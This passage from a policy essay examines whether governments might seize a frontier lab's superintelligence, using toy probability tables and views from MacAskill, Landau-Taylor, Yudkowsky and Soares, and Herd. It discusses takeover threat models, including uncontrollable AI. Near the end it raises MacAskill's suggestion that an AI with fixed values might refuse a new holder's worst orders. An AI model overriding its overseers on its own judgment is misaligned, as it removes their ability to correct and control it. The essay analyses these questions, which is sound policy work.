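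Refusing the government has become riskier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) observes that the government may now be able to use the 2018 act against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic was able to refuse because most of its customers had no connection to the military, and because a judge intervened before many of them left. A lab that earned half its revenue from defence work would find refusing much harder, and it would know about the precedent before it began to negotiate.

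Hegseth could also turn to other suppliers. He told Amodei that he had many, and within days he was using them. Amodei's offer to help the department move to a competitor was useful only because such alternatives existed. In the takeover scenario, one lab is far ahead, so if it refused, the department could not buy a comparable system elsewhere. Officials would then have much less reason to walk away from the lab and much more reason to carry out the threat that Hegseth made but did not carry out. The reported eagerness for Mythos at the height of the quarrel over Claude is a small sign of how they might behave.

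## What a takeover would leave of the developers' hope

The developers' hope depends on the careful lab both solving alignment and staying in charge, but success at alignment could make a takeover more likely. A superintelligence that nobody can steer is a danger to the officials who seize it as well as to everyone else, while one that reliably does what its operator asks is safe for them to use and therefore much more tempting to take.

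### A system that obeys its holder

A lab can train a system to follow its operators' instructions, or it can give the system values that stay the same no matter who operates it. Obedience makes mistakes easier to correct, but the system will be just as obedient to whoever takes it over. An obedient system will produce good results only if whoever controls it cares about people in general, and the lab can ensure that only while it has control.

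Once a ruler who cares mainly about his own power understands this, he can use the police and the army to take control of the lab and then tell the system to keep him in office. He doesn't need to know anything about alignment, since the lab has already done that work. A Chinese lab that disagreed with Beijing about what its system was for would certainly be overruled. An American lab could go to court, though perhaps too late to stop officials from copying the model weights.

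Halting development wouldn't fully remove the problem. Governments would have to enforce a worldwide halt, and they would decide when it ended and who could build superintelligence afterwards. Researchers might use the extra years to solve alignment, and an authoritarian government might then capture the project that used their solution.

### Persuading Washington

People who warn about AI may help to bring the military in. Landau-Taylor (2025), a former organiser among Yudkowsky's readers, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that they have made this kind of mistake before. They told entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and enormously powerful, and some of those entrepreneurs set out to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky's arguments inspired the team that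 founded OpenAI. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared, and both admitted that it might.

He expects legislators to react much as the entrepreneurs did. In his view, whenever the US government has become convinced in the past hundred years that a new technology is important, it has developed that technology for military purposes. Strict regulation would therefore just move AI research from companies to the government, "most likely via the military", and most likely with the same researchers, who would lose their say over what the work was for.

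Landau-Taylor also denies that the people who worry most about AI would use it better than anyone else. The Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, once hoped that training in clear thinking would make them exceptionally competent, but they had given up that hope by about 2017. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, used to think they were unusually unselfish. Then in 2022 police arrested one of their biggest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, for an enormous fraud. These failures weaken the assumption that careful developers would be much better than officials, though they don't show that the developers would be worse.

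By late 2026 only part of his prediction had come true. Officials now treated frontier models as a security matter, but the government was still mostly testing, buying and restricting what private companies built. Landau-Taylor's claim that there is no reason to expect superintelligence soon has held up less well, given how accurate Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been. Landau-Taylor's main advice is to make institutions more competent, but that could take decades, and developers may not have that long.

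His essay drew dozens of replies on the forum LessWrong, in a thread also called *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Several readers objected that he had misunderstood why they wanted extra time. They wanted it for technical research on alignment, which accumulates even while governments get worse. One reader estimated that the world spent $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government that began to care about both could increase safety spending far more easily. This is a good answer if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, but it doesn't help a developer who builds a controllable system and then loses it to a government.

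Other replies do bear on who would be in charge. An organiser from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, argued that a pause is valuable mainly because achieving it requires a public that understands AI, governments that act on the public's wishes, and a way to check that countries are keeping a treaty. Another reader thought military people were more used to planning against adversaries than start-up founders are, and less inclined to "move fast and break things". A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* added that slower progress would leave time to learn from accidents that do damage without killing everyone. If they are right, a slow and public takeover would be considerably less dangerous than a hurried one.

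A riskier suggestion on LessWrong was to tell the US government that it is in a race to solve alignment, because whoever solves it first "wins the future of the galaxy". That might bring in a lot of money for safety research. But it would also lead officials to see an aligned system as a prize, and the most obvious way to win it would be to take over the lab closest to building one.

### Putting numbers on the four premises

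A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the hope depends on the developer staying in charge. Suppose the careful developer has a 50 per cent chance of getting there first. If it does, there is a 70 per cent chance that the system is aligned, then a 90 per cent chance that the developer is still in charge when it matters, and then an 80 per cent chance that the developer uses the system well. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 25 per cent.

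If a takeover is likely, and only the chance of staying in charge changes, falling from 90 to 30 per cent, the result drops to about 8 per cent. Working harder on speed and safety wouldn't make up the difference. Even if a lab were certain to get there first and to solve alignment, the result would be 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, which is still slightly less than before.

But this calculation counts every takeover as a failure, and a state might also use the system well. Let *c* be the chance that the developer stays in charge, and *s* the chance that the state uses the system well if it takes over. The chance that the careful developer builds an aligned system first is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. The chance that it does so and that either the developer or the state then uses the system well is 0.35 × [0.8*c* + *s*(1 − *c*)].

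| Chance that the state uses it well | Good result if the developer probably stays in charge (90%) | Good result if a takeover is likely (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 27% | 21% |
| 80% | 28% | 28% |
| 90% | 28% | 30% |

If the state has an even chance of using the system well, a likely takeover lowers the overall chance of a good outcome by about 6 percentage points instead of 17. The takeover makes no difference if the state is as likely as the developer to use the system well, and it helps if the state is more likely to. So a founder who calls a takeover a disaster has to believe that he is much more likely to use the system well than the officials who would replace him.

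The formula leaves out how a takeover would affect the chance of alignment. A takeover could lower that chance if the best safety researchers resigned or a rival state raced harder in response. It could also raise it, because a government might merge the competing projects and, as Seth Herd suggests in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, governments typically have more patience than corporations. The formula also ignores the half of cases in which a less careful company builds the system first, where the state might be taking it from a worse developer.

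Finally, the calculation treats all failures as equally bad. A tyrant with a perfectly obedient superintelligence might create a world much worse than one without superintelligence. Anyone who gives that possibility much weight should care more about who controls the system than they would based on these percentages alone.

### What a reasonable government might keep

An elected government could well be a better trustee than a founder, because it has a mandate and voters can remove it. Founders have mostly asked people to trust their character, and Landau-Taylor's examples suggest that good intentions are poor evidence of how people behave with power. However, a secret project would probably answer only to a president and a few officials, so the comparison is between one small group and another. Herd has looked for arguments about which leaders could be trusted with this much power, and he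 calls all the arguments he has found "highly incomplete".

A state's goals may differ from humanity's without being monstrous. An American government would probably want to be safe from attack, cure diseases and make its citizens richer, and most people elsewhere want those things for themselves. Herd thinks a government might share the benefits readily, because it would give up little by doing so when the total is growing exponentially. That is plausible for medicines and cheap energy, but a government can send vaccines to every country and still keep the power to make all the important decisions. This would be a problem when countries disagree, for example over territory, religion or migration, because one of them could always get its way.

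How much of the developers' hope survives depends on what they hoped for. Much of the century of medical and economic progress Amodei hoped for could still happen, since it depends more on scientists, clinical trials and money than on Anthropic being in charge. That progress would be most likely under military oversight, because officials would have little reason to stop a cancer programme, though they might slow some releases and restrict work on dangerous biology.

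OpenAI's hopes are more vulnerable to a takeover. A government that answers to its own voters would decide how widely to spread the benefits. Avoiding the "AGI dictatorship" that Sutskever and Brockman feared would depend on courts, legislators and officials who might no longer be able to refuse an order.

Yudkowsky's 2004 plan would probably not survive at all, because it gives no special role to whoever launches the AI. A government could adopt the plan after seizing the project, but it would have to give up the advantage it had seized the project to gain.

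### How far a decent future can fall short

All these hopes assume that good use is fairly easy to recognise. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) disagrees. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still miss most of the value it might have had.

MacAskill divides the value of the future into two factors. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe such as extinction this century. "Flourishing" is how good the future is if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. He illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future 10 per cent as good as it could be, and says these figures are close to his own views. Multiplying them gives 8 per cent of the best feasible value. Preventing every catastrophe would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain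 of 2 points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

In these essays, a best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half of its value. Few futures might reach half, partly because value may be the product of several factors. If a society did 60 per cent as well as possible on each of five factors, it would achieve less than 8 per cent of the best result. The society might be rich, peaceful and free, for instance, but treat conscious digital beings as property. The percentages are very speculative and depend on contested views about what makes a future good.

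If MacAskill is even roughly right, the 80 per cent chance of good use in the earlier calculation is a chance of a decent future rather than a very good one. A founder who kept control would probably miss the very good future too. He might impose the limited idea of a good world that he had when he started the company.

Even if few possible futures are good, people could still reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. People could similarly bring about a good future if some of them come to hold good moral views and bargain with the rest. Groups that care about different things can each give up what matters less to them.

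Bargaining only works if nobody can ignore the others, so a takeover could do more damage here than the earlier sum implies. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists intense concentration of power among the things that could prevent such bargains, along with the tyranny of the majority, in which voters might ban something extremely valuable because they dislike it. An elected government with a decisive strategic advantage could block these bargains as thoroughly as a founder could.

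### Whether a bad start can be corrected

A takeover that began badly might still improve, perhaps when a new president was elected or Congress realized what was happening. This hope depends on there being no lock-in, a term that *Here Are The Pathways* uses broadly for any feature of the world, usually a harmful one, that stays in place for centuries or longer.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill lists developments that he thinks could make lasting control much easier, some of which may come within the lifetimes of people now alive. They include institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the first immortal beings and the widespread settlement of space. Each of the first three would remove an old source of change. AI systems enforcing a constitution would not retire and be replaced by younger judges with different ideas.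 A world government would have no rival to overtake it, and a ruler who never died would have no successor.

He isn't very confident that any of this will happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. On his estimate, most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100, which suggests that one bad decision by one government need not determine the long-term future. But a third is an average, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would be among the actors most able to determine that future early.

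Much depends on what officials do in the first months after a takeover. If their powers expire unless the legislature renews them, and courts and other countries still have capable AI of their own, later leaders can undo a bad choice. But if officials immediately use the system to disable everyone who might challenge them, an election four years later may change very little.

### The view that nobody would be in control

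Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer thinks it matters much who holds a superintelligence, because he doubts that anyone would control it. He and Nate Soares discuss whose values a superintelligence should have in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". They say nobody can yet give an AI any particular goals, so a general who seized the first superintelligence would have no more control over it than its builders had.

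They don't think good intentions would make AI safe either. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, another answer in the supplement, compares AI engineers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl. Those operators had a well-understood reactor and careful manuals, but they neglected the manuals and the reactor exploded. AI engineers have no such manuals, because nobody understands the inside of the systems well enough to write them. People also usually learn to solve problems like this by trial and error, which is impossible if the first error kills everyone. The research leaders of Yudkowsky's old nonprofit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

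If the chance of alignment is 1 per cent instead of 70, a takeover is almost irrelevant. By the earlier calculation, the developers' plan would then have a 0.36 per cent chance of success if they probably stay in charge and a 0.12 per cent chance if a takeover is likely, a tiny difference compared with the danger to everyone's lives.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to asking the question. They call it a trap because arguing over who should hold superintelligence encourages governments to see it as a prize and race for it. The warning is fair, but avoiding the subject is unlikely to stop the race. An official who thinks superintelligence is probably uncontrollable may still fear that a rival will find a way to control it, and may want his own country to try first.

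Daniel Kokotajlo takes both dangers seriously. In an interview with Rodriguez for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that whoever controls all the AIs in future will not need humans. But he also said that "right now, nobody" decides what those AIs value, which he blamed on the unsolved alignment problem.

The weight Yudkowsky and Soares's view deserves depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree widely about that. Nobody knows how well the methods that work on today's models will work on a superintelligence. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably put off the question of who controls the system, but a developer who thinks alignment has even a one in five chance of success can't, because if it succeeds, the choices of whoever is in control could shape everything that follows.

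### What developers could do now

Yudkowsky and Soares would tell a developer to stop and to support an international ban. A lab that stopped alone would leave the field to others, so they address their advice to world leaders. Countries with different values can still agree that they would rather not die. If leaders must discuss how humanity might one day use superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares want them to avoid any proposal that rewards whoever finishes first. They still like Yudkowsky's old idea of following humanity's shared wishes, and they would include all living humans, mainly because many people who otherwise disagree could accept that.

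A developer that carries on could bind itself in advance. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have "good, reflective values" and not merely to accept correction. Such a system might refuse a new holder's worst orders, at least until someone retrained it. But he also thinks it would be a great mistake to commit today to one vision of the future, so a founder should be careful about making his own values permanent. It is safer for a lab to commit to a process than to an outcome. For example, it could publicly promise not to run a decisive system until courts, legislators and outside inspectors could check on whoever commanded it. That promise would mean most if the lab made it before it had such a system to protect.

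MacAskill's priority is to keep power spread out. He wants to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can reach a very good future without deciding now what that future is. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and they would make major decisions carefully. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he describes viatopia as a way station and contrasts it with aiming directly at utopia. For a lab, pursuing it would mean giving up the ambition to be the one project that decides the future, and helping other institutions and countries get capable AI of their own. Herd fears that one of several holders of such AI might strike first, which is a reason not to spread it too widely.

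The remaining option is to help the state prepare. Landau-Taylor wants officials who understand the fields they regulate, and such officials would be useful whether the government supervised the labs or took them over. But briefing officials can also bring a takeover closer, since an official who learns what superintelligence could do has a new reason to want it. Herd separates telling governments about the dangers of uncontrolled AGI from telling them about the power of controlled AGI, and he wants careful analysis before anyone starts telling them about that power. A developer who helps would do more good by working out who may give the system orders, how long emergency powers last and who can inspect the project than by showing generals what the system can do.
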